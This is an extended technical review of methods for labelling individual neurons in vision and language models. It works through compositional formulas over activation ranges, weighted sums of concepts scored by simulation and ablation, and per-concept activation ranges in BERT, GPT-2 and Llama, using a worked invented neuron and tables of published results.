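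The heuristic finds the same formula as the slow beam search, but that formula may not be the best one, because a beam search can discard a concept early that would have been useful in a longer formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that always finds the best formula. Beam search had missed it for 9 per cent of neurons in ResNet18, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet161. The best formulas scored only slightly higher, though. For the ResNet18 neurons where the two searches disagreed, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

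Formulas with the same score can suggest different things about a neuron. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so nothing supports that reading. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU without that implication. However, the optimal search is too slow for routine use, taking about 96 minutes per neuron on Broden, compared with less than two minutes for the heuristic.

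### The invented neuron again

The snow-and-dog neuron has an activation of 9 on 40 snow images, 4 on 600 dog images, and 0.3 on 9,360 other images. For simplicity, we assume that each image is a single region and that the other images contain no snow or dogs.

The top 0.5 per cent consists of 50 images, 40 of snow and 10 of dogs. The label "snow" has an IoU of 40/50, or 0.8. The formula "snow OR dog" covers all 50 but also 590 dog images outside the range, so its IoU is 50/640, or 0.08. Network Dissection and Mu and Andreas's method would therefore both return "snow".

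"Snow" gets a perfect score for the range around 9, and "dog" gets one for the range around 4. A single range covering all activations above 1 would also have revealed both concepts, since "snow OR dog" fits it perfectly. Separate ranges also show that snow goes with strong activations and dogs with moderate ones.

The algorithm always returns a formula, even for the faint activations of 0.3. Suppose 60 per cent of all the images contain sky, whatever else they show. The label "sky" then has an IoU of about 0.58 for the lowest range, although the neuron does not respond to sky.

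K-means can also choose poor ranges, because it uses only the activation values and how often they occur. If the faint activations were spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the best division into five groups would use three for this background, one for dogs and one for snow. If snow activated the neuron at 4.5 instead of 9, the best division would put snow and dogs in the same range and use the other four for the background. A formula with OR could still recover both concepts, but it would no longer show which of them activates the neuron more.

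### Ranges that mean nothing in particular

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco tested the method on the last convolutional layer of ResNet18, using labelled scene images from ADE20K. The formulas' IoU averaged 0.15 over the five ranges, compared with 0.08 for a single formula on the top 0.5 per cent and 0.05 for Network Dissection.

The researchers point out that the average behind this apparent improvement depends heavily on the weakest activations. Many low ranges received the same kind of generic formula that the algorithm gives to every range of an untrained network. The researchers call such a formula a default label, and they call a range that receives one unspecialised.

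| Range | ResNet18, IoU | ResNet18, unspecialised | DenseNet161, IoU | DenseNet161, unspecialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 0.14 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 0.26 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 0.26 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.20 | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 0.11 | 5% |

The DenseNet161 layer has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative and values near zero fall in the middle ranges. The unspecialised ranges are also in the middle. So in both networks, activations near zero mostly lack a nameable concept, whether or not they are the lowest.

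The highest IoU scores also occur for activations near zero, where the formulas are least informative. The likely reason is that larger regions overlap more by chance. If a range covers a third of all pixels and a formula covers half of them, their IoU will be about 0.25 even if the two are unrelated. If the range covers 0.5 per cent and the formula 1 per cent, the IoU expected by chance is about 0.003. A score of 0.09 in the highest range can therefore be much better evidence of a real match than 0.27 in the lowest. In an appendix, La Rosa and his co-authors describe an existing variant of IoU that subtracts the overlap expected by chance, but their search maximises the ordinary score.

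A default label means that no formula built from the available labels fits better than one that would also fit random activations. The activations may still carry a concept that the dataset has no label for. Even so, the untrained networks are a good control, and they support the top-k definition on one point. It probably loses little that people could name by leaving out ResNet18's weakest activations.

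The results for the middle ranges are evidence against defining a neuron's concept by its top-k inputs. In ResNet18, ranges 3 and 4 almost never received a default label, and their formulas scored slightly higher on IoU than range 5's. Size may explain this small difference, but the results give no evidence that only the top range has a describable concept.

None of these formulas fits closely, however. In range 5, the average formula covers 22 per cent of the area where the neuron's activation is in the range, and only 18 per cent of the area that the formula covers has activations in the range. Mu and Andreas suggest three reasons for such gaps in their results: noisy activations, mistakes by the neuron, and concepts that the dataset does not label. The same reasons could apply here. A formula limited to three concepts also leaves more unexplained than one with ten.

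### Progressive specialisation

In layers with a ReLU, La Rosa and his co-authors noticed that the formulas often become more specific as activation rises, which they call progressive specialisation. Lower ranges match general things such as buildings and sky, while higher ranges match more complex objects. One neuron responds to streets in every range, but in narrower contexts as activation rises. If this is common, many neurons fall somewhere between representing one concept that fades as activation falls and representing several unrelated concepts.

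Part of the pattern could come from the size of the ranges, since large active regions favour concepts that cover large areas. To test this, the researchers varied the threshold for 100 neurons. As they widened the range downwards from the top, colours became more common among the labels and objects less common, even though the two cover similar areas on average. Slices of equal size taken from the top and bottom of the activations also produced different mixtures of labels, so size alone does not seem to explain the pattern.

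Enlarging the activation maps is a more serious concern. The last layer of ResNet18 usually produces a grid of only 7 by 7 values, which the method stretches to the size of the image. If one location has an activation of 9 and its neighbours have 0, smooth enlargement fills the space between them with every value from 0 to 9. The middle ranges then form a ring around the peak, although the neuron never had an intermediate activation there. A formula for those ranges would describe whatever surrounds the object. Enlargement could therefore explain the rings of lower activation that the researchers saw around objects.

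Some of the ring may be real, because a location that contains only the edge of an object should activate the neuron less than one at its centre. Even so, the neuron would be responding more weakly to the same object, not to its surroundings. Scoring the formulas on the original grid would remove the values created by enlargement. Comparing whole images that never reach a high activation would also remove any real part of the ring, because these images contain no peak for a ring to surround.

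### From 31 to 85 per cent

More neurons appear polysemantic when their full activation range is considered. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged 31 per cent of them polysemantic on the basis of their strongest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco also inspected 128 neurons, but counted a neuron as polysemantic unless the labels from all its ranges were related. By that criterion, about 85 per cent were polysemantic. One of their examples responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

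Both figures rest on personal judgement, and the later paper warns readers to treat its numbers as an indication. They can change a lot depending on which concepts count as related. Mu and Andreas counted 28 neurons as meaningful even though the words in their formulas had no obvious connection. For example, the pictures for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all contain vertical rails, which the dataset does not label. Someone judging by the words alone would have called these neurons polysemantic too, raising the polysemantic share from 31 to 53 per cent.

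The two studies also gave their judges different material. Mu and Andreas used one formula of up to ten concepts, while the later team used five formulas of up to three concepts each, or as many as fifteen in total. More formulas give judges more chances to find unrelated concepts. If each of five ranges independently had a 31 per cent chance of containing unrelated concepts, the share of neurons with at least one such range would be $1 - 0.69^5$, or 84 per cent. Ranges of the same neuron are surely not independent, and this calculation ignores mismatches between ranges. But it shows that the share could rise from 31 to 85 per cent even if weaker activations were no more mixed than strong ones.

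Default labels could also have inflated the figure. A list of colours has nothing to do with windmills, so a judge who treated every label as a real concept would find unrelated concepts in almost every neuron. The judges do not seem to have done this for every neuron. Only 7 per cent of the ResNet18 neurons had a lowest range without a default label, yet the judges considered about 15 per cent of neurons to be consistent across all ranges. Unless the two samples differed a good deal, the judges must have disregarded default labels for at least some neurons, or accepted them as related. The paper does not give a rule for this, so it is hard to know how many of the remaining 85 per cent were judged inconsistent because of meaningless labels.

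The result is still some evidence against the top-k definition, because errors of labelling or judgement are unlikely to explain all the differences between ranges. It is much weaker evidence about how many neurons change their meaning. A better test would show judges pictures from two ranges and ask whether they share a concept, without revealing whether the ranges belong to the same neuron. How often judges said yes for pairs from different neurons would show how often people see a connection by chance.

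### Replacing the human labels

All these formulas can use only concepts that people have labelled in the images. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes this restriction while keeping the five ranges. A user writes a list of concepts, and a segmentation model marks where each one appears.

They compared these results with those from human labels for all 512 neurons in the last layer of a ResNet18. The IoU scores were similar and again fell as activation rose, from about 0.21 in the lowest range to 0.08 in the highest. In the lowest range, the default formula contained "building" with human labels and "person" with the model's labels. This difference would be expected if default labels reflect the dataset and its annotations more than the neuron.

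The formulas agreed least in the highest range. From the lowest range to the highest, the formulas from the two sources of labels shared 86, 91, 82, 70 and 56 per cent of their concepts. Some of the differences are trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player". But about 19 per cent of the concepts in the highest range differed from their counterparts and seldom or never appeared in the same images as them. Top activations may have the most specific concepts, but at least with this method, their labels depend most on who or what labelled the images.

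A second test used a ResNet50 trained to tell bird species apart. When the researchers probed it with ADE20K, which has human labels but few of the relevant concepts, some of the best-scoring formulas in the highest range involved "pool table" and "car". The IoU for "pool table" was 0.328, far above the average for range 5 in any of the other experiments. The neuron may well respond to pool tables, but the bird photographs do not contain any, so the label does not help explain how the network classifies birds.

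With an open list of concepts, users can correct some of these problems. One neuron was labelled "trade name" until the researchers added concepts such as "shop window", after which the formula changed and its IoU rose. They could also restrict the list to one kind of concept. For one range of a neuron in the bird network, a list of species and colours gave one formula and a list of body parts gave another. Both helped to describe the neuron, so even a single range need not have only one correct formula.

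In one study, 100 participants looked at regions that activated a neuron within a range and rated how many of the formula's concepts appeared there, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). For the scene network, formulas from human labels and from the segmentation model both averaged 3.53. This suggests that participants could find many of the concepts but not all. The study did not test whether a formula helped them predict how the neuron would respond to a new image.

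### Using the formulas together

Five formulas of three concepts give up to fifteen concepts per neuron, or up to 7,680 for the last layer of ResNet18. A reader also has to work out which ranges matter, because the formulas do not show how many activations each range contains, how much each range affects the output, or whether a label is a default. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco suggest weighting the ranges when averaging their scores. This would make the averages more meaningful but would not shorten the description. Dropping the unspecialised ranges and merging neighbouring ranges with similar formulas would help more.

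The problem of prediction is harder to fix, because someone with a new image needs to know which activation range to expect, and each formula only describes what tends to appear when the activation is in a given range. A region that satisfies the formula for range 5 is usually not in range 5, since the average detection rate for that range is 18 per cent. The region may also satisfy the formulas for ranges 2 and 3, and the method has no rule for choosing among them. Oikarinen and Weng avoid this conflict by giving each concept a weight and adding the weights, so that every image gets a single predicted activation.

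## A weighted sum of concepts for the whole range

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron with a short list of concepts and a weight for each. The list predicts the neuron's activation on any image $x$:

$$s(x) = w_0 + w_1 P(c_1 \mid x) + \dots + w_u P(c_u \mid x)$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the image shows concept $c_i$, $w_i$ is that concept's weight, and $w_0$ is a constant, the activation expected when none of the concepts is present. Under this definition, the neuron's concept is the short list of concepts whose weighted sum comes closest to the real activations over the whole probing dataset.

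For one ResNet-50 neuron, the weighted sum is "2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47". Decapods include crabs and lobsters. CLIP-Dissect labels the same neuron "lobster", while Network Dissection labels it "hand".

### Building the list

The method starts from a table $P$ with a row for each concept and a column for each image. Each entry estimates the probability that the image shows the concept. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) formalizes this idea by defining a concept as a function that takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1.

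Oikarinen and Weng fill in the table in two ways. The first uses the dataset's own labels, so every entry is 0 or 1. For ImageNet they add broader classes, such as "dog" above the individual breeds. The second uses SigLIP, a newer model that matches text to images as CLIP does. SigLIP's raw scores do not match the probabilities a person would give, so they calibrate them:

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(a\, t_i \cdot v_j + ab)$$

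The vectors $t_i$ and $v_j$ are SigLIP's representations of the concept and the image, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to bring the results as close as possible to ImageNet's labels. SigLIP was chosen over CLIP because its training treats each pairing of text and image as a separate yes-or-no question, which suits images that contain several concepts. The vocabulary of 8,438 concepts combines class names, Broden's labels and common English nouns.

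The next step is a regression. Let $q$ be the list of the neuron's activations on 70 per cent of the probing dataset. The method looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\lVert w^\top P - q^\top \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\left(0.99\,\lVert w \rVert_1 + 0.005\,\lVert w \rVert_2^2\right)$$

The first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty on large weights that pushes most of them to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Oikarinen and Weng found it hard to get down to about five concepts this way, so they use the regression weights only to guide a greedy search:

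1. Take the ten unused concepts with the highest regression weights.
2. Add each one in turn to the concepts already chosen, refit the weights without the penalty, and measure the correlation between predicted and real activations on a separate tenth of the images.
3. Keep the concept that gives the highest correlation.
4. Stop at ten concepts, or when no candidate raises the correlation by at least 0.02.

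In the last block of ResNet-50, the lists average 4.4 concepts with labels and 4.7 with SigLIP. Running SigLIP on the images takes half an hour and is done only once. After that, each neuron takes about four seconds.

### The invented neuron, solved

This method recovers the snow-and-dog neuron exactly. Suppose again that no image shows both snow and a dog, and that $P$ contains only zeros and ones. The sum then predicts $w_0 + w_{\text{snow}}$ for the 40 snow images, $w_0 + w_{\text{dog}}$ for the 600 dog images, and $w_0$ for the other 9,360. With three numbers to choose and three groups to fit, the squared error reaches zero when each prediction equals the activation of its group:

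$$w_0 = 0.3, \qquad w_{\text{snow}} = 9 - 0.3 = 8.7, \qquad w_{\text{dog}} = 4 - 0.3 = 3.7$$

The description is therefore 0.3 + 8.7 × snow + 3.7 × dog. Taken separately, "dog" has a correlation of 0.85 with the neuron's activations and "snow" has a correlation of 0.52. The search would pick "dog" first, although the top 15 images all show snow, and then add "snow" to reach a correlation of 1.

"Sky", which the formula search attached to the faint activations, gets no weight. If sky is equally common among snow, dog and other images, knowing whether an image contains sky does not improve any prediction.

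### Scoring a description by its predictions

Oikarinen and Weng test descriptions by simulation, a method Bills and colleagues introduced for language models. A simulator model estimates how likely each listed concept is to appear in a new image, and the weighted sum of these estimates is the predicted activation. The simulator is a larger SigLIP model than the one that helps to write the descriptions. They test on the remaining 20 per cent of the probing dataset, which is 10,000 images for ImageNet, whereas Bills and colleagues used 5 to 10 text excerpts per neuron.

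Their first score is the correlation between predicted and real activations:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \hat{s}(x)\, \hat{a}(x)$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images, and $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{a}$ are the predicted and real activations, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because of the rescaling, a one-word label can be scored the same way, as a list with a single concept of weight 1. Correlation is also one of the few measures that pass two basic sanity checks that Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) devised in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

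The second score, from ablation, measures whether the predictions could stand in for the neuron. Let $L(x)$ be the intact network's loss on an image, $L_{\text{sim}}(x)$ its loss when the prediction replaces the neuron's activation, and $L_{\text{mean}}(x)$ its loss when the neuron's mean replaces it. Then

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_x |L_{\text{sim}}(x) - L(x)|}{\sum_x |L_{\text{mean}}(x) - L(x)|}$$

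Predictions score 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than predicting the mean. This score depends on the scale of the predictions, so Oikarinen and Weng first multiply them by one constant and add another, choosing both to maximise the score on the validation images.

### Results

The correlation scores below are averages over all neurons in the second-to-last layer of each network. Network Dissection and MILAN need activation maps, so Oikarinen and Weng left both methods out for the last three networks.

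| Network (training data) | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sum, labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.187 | 0.292 | 0.377 |
| ResNet-18 (Places365) | 0.204 | 0.156 | 0.221 | 0.339 | 0.437 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-100) | – | – | 0.230 | 0.433 | 0.497 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | – | – | 0.172 | 0.324 | 0.349 |
| ViT-L/32 (ImageNet) | – | – | 0.055 | 0.188 | 0.218 |

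The weighted sums score highest in every comparison, and with SigLIP their scores are roughly double CLIP-Dissect's or higher. But they have two advantages at once, since they can name several concepts and they fit all the images instead of only the hundred that activate the neuron most strongly.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, scored lists cut down to one concept, which helps show how much of the gain comes from choosing a better first concept and how much from adding more. On ResNet-50, the best single label scores 0.179, slightly below the 0.190 they measured for CLIP-Dissect, so with labels the whole gain comes from the additional concepts. With SigLIP, the single concept does better, at 0.241. On ViT-B/16, the best single label scores 0.270 against CLIP-Dissect's 0.185, and the full list reaches 0.324, so most of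 the improvement comes from choosing a better first concept.

This fits the split in vision transformers between clear neurons and uninterpretable ones. Both kinds get short lists, and the average length is below two concepts in both ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32. Some of the clear neurons have correlations above 0.9, which no neuron in the convolutional networks reached. All these scores are for neurons inside the network's blocks, measured after a non-linear function has acted on each neuron separately. The values in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output, are much harder to describe. Their scores average 0.146 in the last block of ViT-B/16, compared with 0.349 for the neurons. This is probably because no function acts on the residual stream's values one by one, so there is no particular reason for a single value to mean more than a mixture of values.

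Early layers are also difficult. In ResNet-50's first three blocks, the SigLIP lists score between 0.22 and 0.27. The table $P$ records whether a concept appears in an image but not where, which makes it harder to describe neurons that respond to edges and textures. Oikarinen and Weng suggest labeling each region instead, which would make the table much larger.

The greedy search has little effect on the score. Keeping the five concepts with the highest regression weights scores the same with SigLIP and slightly better with labels, at 0.314 against 0.292 for the greedy search. The search mainly helps by giving simple neurons shorter lists.

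The SigLIP lists may score well because the simulator used to test them is a similar model, and related models may match words to images in the same unusual ways. Oikarinen and Weng repeated the test on ResNet-50 with a CLIP model as the simulator. The score fell from 0.377 to 0.296 for the SigLIP lists, from 0.292 to 0.255 for the label lists, and from 0.187 to 0.173 for CLIP-Dissect. The similarity between the models therefore inflates the SigLIP lists' lead, but they still score highest without it.

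### An ablation score of 0.07

The ablation scores on ResNet-50 are all low. The SigLIP lists average 0.073 and the label lists 0.043, while CLIP-Dissect gets 0.022, Network Dissection 0.017 and MILAN 0.014. A score of 0.073 means that replacing the neuron's activations with the predictions still causes 93 per cent of the disturbance caused by replacing them with their mean.

A rough calculation shows why a respectable correlation gives such a low ablation score. Even after the best rescaling, predictions with correlation $\rho$ leave errors whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times that of the activations themselves. If the damage to the network grows in proportion to the error, the ablation score should be about

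$$\alpha \approx 1 - \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$$

For a correlation of 0.377, this gives 0.074, almost exactly the score that Oikarinen and Weng measured. For small $\rho$ the expression is close to $\rho^2/2$, which would also explain the quadratic relationship they observed between the two scores. By the same formula, a description would need a correlation of about 0.87 to account for half of a neuron's effect.

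Oikarinen and Weng argued against top-k descriptions because the strongest inputs account for very little of a neuron's effect, as their Top Impact measurements showed. By their ablation score, the weighted sum also leaves most of the effect unexplained. They suggest that the neurons may have no simple description, the descriptions may be poor, or the simulator may be poor. They believe that much of the problem lies with the neurons. The transformer neurons with correlations above 0.9 give this some support, since they show that the simulator can do very well when a neuron matches a concept it can detect. But swapping simulators lowered the score by 0.08, so the scores also depend a good deal on which simulator makes the predictions.

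### Neurons 136 and 140

Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 is the real neuron closest to the invented one. Oikarinen and Weng divided its activation range, from zero to the maximum, into eight equal steps and plotted the share of images in each step that belonged to each class. Snow and skiing make up much of the upper steps, and dog-like animals replace them in the lower steps. The label-based list gives "snowmobile" a weight of 2.78, "ski" 2.60 and "sled" 1.97. It also includes the animals, which the methods based on top activations miss.

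Neuron 140 responds to birds, more strongly to some kinds than to others. "Bird" would be a fair one-word description of its whole range. A label based on its top images could easily be too narrow, but it would not be wrong in the way that "snow" is wrong for neuron 136.

The contrast in the chart may be smaller than it looks. Sled dogs often appear in snow, and ImageNet gives each photograph a single class, so a husky on a snowfield counts as a dog and not as snow. Some of neuron 136's apparent response to dogs could be a weaker response to the snow around them. Comparing dogs photographed indoors with other indoor photographs would show whether the neuron responds to the dogs themselves. Other pairings are harder to explain this way. For example, a neuron in ViT-L/32 responds to military ships and aircraft and also to bald eagles.

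Weights can be compared only within one version of the table, and even then only roughly. For the crustacean neuron, "wind instrument" has a weight of 1.30 in the label version and 3.47 in the SigLIP version. This may be because SigLIP gives lower probabilities to images that show an instrument, and the weight rises to compensate.

### What a sum cannot express

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on images that show water but no boat, and 0 on all others. The weighted sum "water − boat" is right for water alone, for water with a boat, and for neither, but it predicts −1 for a boat without water. No other weights get all four cases right. Replacing negative predictions with zero would fix this example, but Oikarinen and Weng don't do this when they compute predictions. Their published search also tries concepts from the highest weight to the lowest, so concepts with negative weights come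 last.

Neurons of this kind seem to be common. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) took the 100 images that most activate each channel in ResNet-50's last layer before the classifier and pasted a small patch into one corner of each. The average activation fell from 0.18 to 0.16 with random patches, and to 0.03 with patches chosen because they activate the channel least. Several channels responded to features of one dog breed and were suppressed by those of a similar breed.

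Hesse and colleagues add that Linear Explanations uses activations after the ReLU, which hide any suppression below zero. Suppression can still show up when an image contains both a concept that excites the neuron and one that inhibits it. But such images may be rare, and a regression on the values before the ReLU would have many more examples of suppression to fit.

A weight also makes the prediction rise or fall steadily with the probability of a concept. This is a problem when a neuron responds most to a moderate amount of something, such as a sky half covered in cloud, and less to clear and overcast skies. The sum can describe that neuron only if "partly cloudy sky" is a separate concept in the vocabulary. The problem does not arise for concepts that belong to the middle of the activation range, as dogs do for the invented neuron.

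Each weight is also an average. If half of the dog images had an activation of 1 and the other half 7, "dog" would still get a weight of 3.7, and a reader of the description couldn't tell that no dog image produced an activation near 4.

Rare concepts are the hardest case for replacing the top-k definition. Squared error is summed over all images, so a concept that appears in very few of them can do little to reduce it. If the invented neuron had 4 snow images instead of 40, "dog" alone would reach a correlation of 0.981. Adding "snow" could raise this by at most 0.019, which is below the required 0.02, so the search would stop and return "dog". The description would then leave out the four images that activate the neuron most. For a rare but important concept, such as a weapon in a dataset of street scenes, looking at the top few images would be safer.

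### Sums and logical formulas

Oikarinen and Weng prefer weighted sums to logical formulas because a formula requires first turning each activation into a yes or no, and because sums are much faster to find. They also think Clustered Compositional Explanations produces descriptions that are too complicated to follow.

Oikarinen and colleagues later scored both kinds of description with the same simulator. To get a prediction from a formula, they multiplied probabilities for AND, used $1-(1-p)(1-q)$ for OR, and used $1-p$ for NOT. For the five ranges, they multiplied each formula's result by the midpoint of its range and added the products. They also included INVERT, which builds formulas from a dataset's class labels.

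| Description | Concepts per neuron | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Time for the ResNet-50 layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One formula for the top activations | 3 | 0.140 | 0.047 | 92 hours |
| Five ranges, one concept each | 5 | 0.099 | 0.053 | 87 hours |
| Five ranges, three concepts each | 15 | 0.151 | 0.057 | 275 hours |
| INVERT | 3 | 0.234 | 0.110 | 24 hours |
| Weighted sum, labels | 4.4 and 2.0 | 0.292 | 0.324 | 1 hour |

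The difference in speed is clear, but the difference in accuracy is harder to interpret. The first three rows use Broden's labels, which lack most of the animal species that ImageNet networks distinguish, and Oikarinen and colleagues say this probably explains those rows' low scores. The rule for combining ranges may also reduce accuracy. It works for the invented neuron, where it gives about 9 for snow and 4 for dogs, but when an image satisfies the formulas for several ranges, the rule adds those ranges' midpoints, and the total can exceed the neuron's highest activation.

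INVERT is the fairest comparison because its vocabulary is also the dataset's labels. On ResNet-50, INVERT with one concept scores 0.187, slightly above the 0.179 of a sum with one concept. The sum scores higher only when it uses more concepts, and its lists are then longer than INVERT's. The sums are also fitted to maximise something close to correlation, whereas INVERT and the other formula methods optimise different objectives. I take the ResNet-50 figures as modest evidence for sums, though the gap on ViT-B/16 is much wider.

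Formulas have the advantage of allowing a NOT, but a NOT found by the search may not mean that the excluded concept suppresses the neuron. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches showing the concept that one of Mu and Andreas's formulas had excluded, the channels' activations fell no further than with random patches. A formula can contain "NOT blue" simply because the active regions rarely overlap with blue regions, even if blue doesn't suppress the neuron.

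The two kinds of description also have somewhat different uses. La Rosa and Gilpin present formulas as a way to describe where in an image a neuron is active, and distinguish them from methods that relate activations to whole images. The weighted sum first averages each activation map into a single number, so it cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to boats from one that responds to the water around them if boats and water always appear together. But the sum is better for predicting how strongly a neuron will respond to a new image.

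### Later work

Other researchers have used the scoring more than the weighted lists. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) compare their labels with those of other methods partly by correlating neuron activations with SigLIP's scores for each label. But their own method has a language model propose concepts, generates five pictures of each, and returns the single concept whose pictures activate the neuron most, so it rewards only strong activation. They do not compare their method with Linear Explanations.

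The labelling method in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also starts from the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. It adds a second set of images that look similar but activate the neuron weakly, and a model then describes what the first set has that the second lacks. The method uses these weaker activations only to make the description of the strong ones more precise.

Oikarinen and Weng expected their method to work unchanged on sparse autoencoder features, which they hoped would be easier to describe than neurons. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies simulation to such features in vision models, but uses one-sentence descriptions such as "green vegetation" instead of weighted lists. The same Gemma model writes the description and predicts activations from captions of image patches. Oikarinen and Weng had advised against this, because a model that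 misinterprets a word the same way in both steps can give a bad description a good score.

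## An activation range for each concept in language models

A weighted sum gives each concept a single number per neuron, so it cannot show how much the neuron's activation varies among inputs that share the concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) makes that variation part of the definition. Its method, NeuronLens, starts from a concept and identifies which of a neuron's activations belong to it. Clustered Compositional Explanations instead starts from the activations, dividing them into ranges with K-means and then searching for a formula that fits each range.

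In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, Haider and colleagues call activation ranges "the true fundamental unit of interpretability". Most of the results below come from the revised version, which they published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

Here, a neuron is one component of a language model's hidden state, the list of numbers passed from one layer to the next for each token. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons of this kind in BERT.

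### From labelled texts to a range

The concepts are the classes of labelled datasets. AG-News has four (world, sports, business, and science and technology), Emotions has six, and DBPedia-14 sorts encyclopaedia entries into 14 types, such as companies. For a concept $c$, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the training texts and record every neuron's activation at one token. For GPT-2 and Llama this is the last token, where the model is about to name the class.
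2. Rank the neurons by their average absolute activation on texts from class $c$, and keep the top 30 or 50 per cent. These are the "salient" neurons.
3. For each salient neuron, compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its activations on texts from class $c$.
4. Assign the concept this range of the neuron's activations:

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

If the activations follow a normal distribution, the range covers 98.76 per cent of them. The other 1.24 per cent is split evenly between the two ends, so the range leaves out the class's strongest activations. In a class of 10,000 texts, about 62 would lie above the upper end, including all of the top 15. The top-k definition uses only those top texts, whereas NeuronLens defines the concept by the typical ones.

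The method works well for the invented snow-and-dog neuron. Suppose the neuron's activations vary around their earlier values with a standard deviation of 1. Snow then gets a range of 6.5 to 11.5 and dogs get 1.5 to 6.5, and each range includes only 0.6 per cent of the other group's images. But the method also gives a range to every other labelled concept. If sky is equally common in all three groups of images, "sky" gets a range of about −3.0 to 4.1, which includes more than half of the dog images, even though the neuron does not respond to sky.

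Step 2 is supposed to filter out such cases, but a neuron can have a high average activation for one class without distinguishing it from the others. In GPT-2, Haider and colleagues found neurons in the top 5 per cent for all four AG-News classes. Of these, neuron 480 has partly separate activations for the different classes, while neuron 675 has almost the same distribution for all four.

### How Gaussian the activations are

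A mean and standard deviation summarize a class fairly only if its activations form a single, roughly symmetrical hump. Haider and colleagues checked this in three ways. Skewness measures asymmetry and is 0 for a Gaussian. In GPT-2, it averaged between −0.009 and 0.002 on all five datasets. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are and is 3 for a Gaussian. It averaged between 3.0 and 3.9. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the activations, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that of a Gaussian. They accepted any gap up to 0.1, and 94 to 100 per cent of neurons passed.

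The 0.1 tolerance is loose. An even mixture of two Gaussians whose means are four standard deviations apart has two obvious peaks but would pass, with a statistic of about 0.099. Kurtosis is better at detecting this kind of split, since the same mixture has a kurtosis of only 1.7. The measured average kurtosis values are all at least 3, which suggests that two-peaked classes are uncommon, though some could exist despite the high averages.

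A Gaussian shape is also little evidence that a neuron represents the class. If a class had no connection with a neuron's activations, the activations for that class would follow the neuron's overall distribution, which may also be Gaussian. In GPT-2, for example, 98.7 per cent of layer 3 neurons passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on AG-News, but the class distributions only begin to separate around layers 5 and 6.

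Haider and colleagues took ten texts each from the lower end, middle and upper end of a range and asked Gemini Pro what each set had in common, to see what changes along the range. For one Llama neuron's "business" range, the middle texts report takeovers and company earnings, while the upper texts lean towards technology, with stories about the chip designer Arm and the software company Oracle. Gemini classed the lower texts as closest to world or sports news. One of them, headlined "Put Me in, Coach!", is about the leather company Coach joining a stock index. This is weak evidence, because the researchers told Gemini which part of the range each set came from and had it choose among the dataset's labels. If the pattern is real, the neuron's activation shifts gradually as a story gets closer to a neighbouring class, and there may be no natural boundary between one range and the next.

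### How much of another concept a range catches

How specific a range is depends on how far apart the classes lie. Suppose two classes have Gaussian activations of equal width, and their means are $d$ standard deviations apart. The share of the second class that falls inside the first class's range is

$$\Phi(2.5 - d) - \Phi(-2.5 - d)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. The last column of the table assumes that the two classes are equally common, so a random guess would be right half the time.

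| Distance between means | Share of the other class inside the range | Share of texts inside the range that belong to the right class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 93% | 51% |
| 2 standard deviations | 69% | 59% |
| 3 standard deviations | 31% | 76% |
| 4 standard deviations | 7% | 94% |

If the two curves were two standard deviations apart, they would look different on a plot, but an activation inside the range would be only slightly better evidence for the class than a coin toss. The definition ensures that nearly every text with the concept falls inside the range, but someone reading a neuron's activation wants to know whether a text inside the range has the concept, and the definition doesn't ensure that it does.

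Haider and colleagues conclude that the distributions have "limited overlap". Their counts support this for BERT, but much less for GPT-2 and Llama. They computed the overlap between every pair of classes from AUROC, which measures how often a text from one class has a higher activation than a text from another. In BERT, between 52 and 86 per cent of pairs overlapped by less than 25 per cent, depending on the dataset. In GPT-2 on AG-News, only 23 per cent of pairs overlapped by less than 25 per cent, and half overlapped by more than 50 per cent. In Llama on Emotions, the corresponding figures were 4 and 76 per cent.

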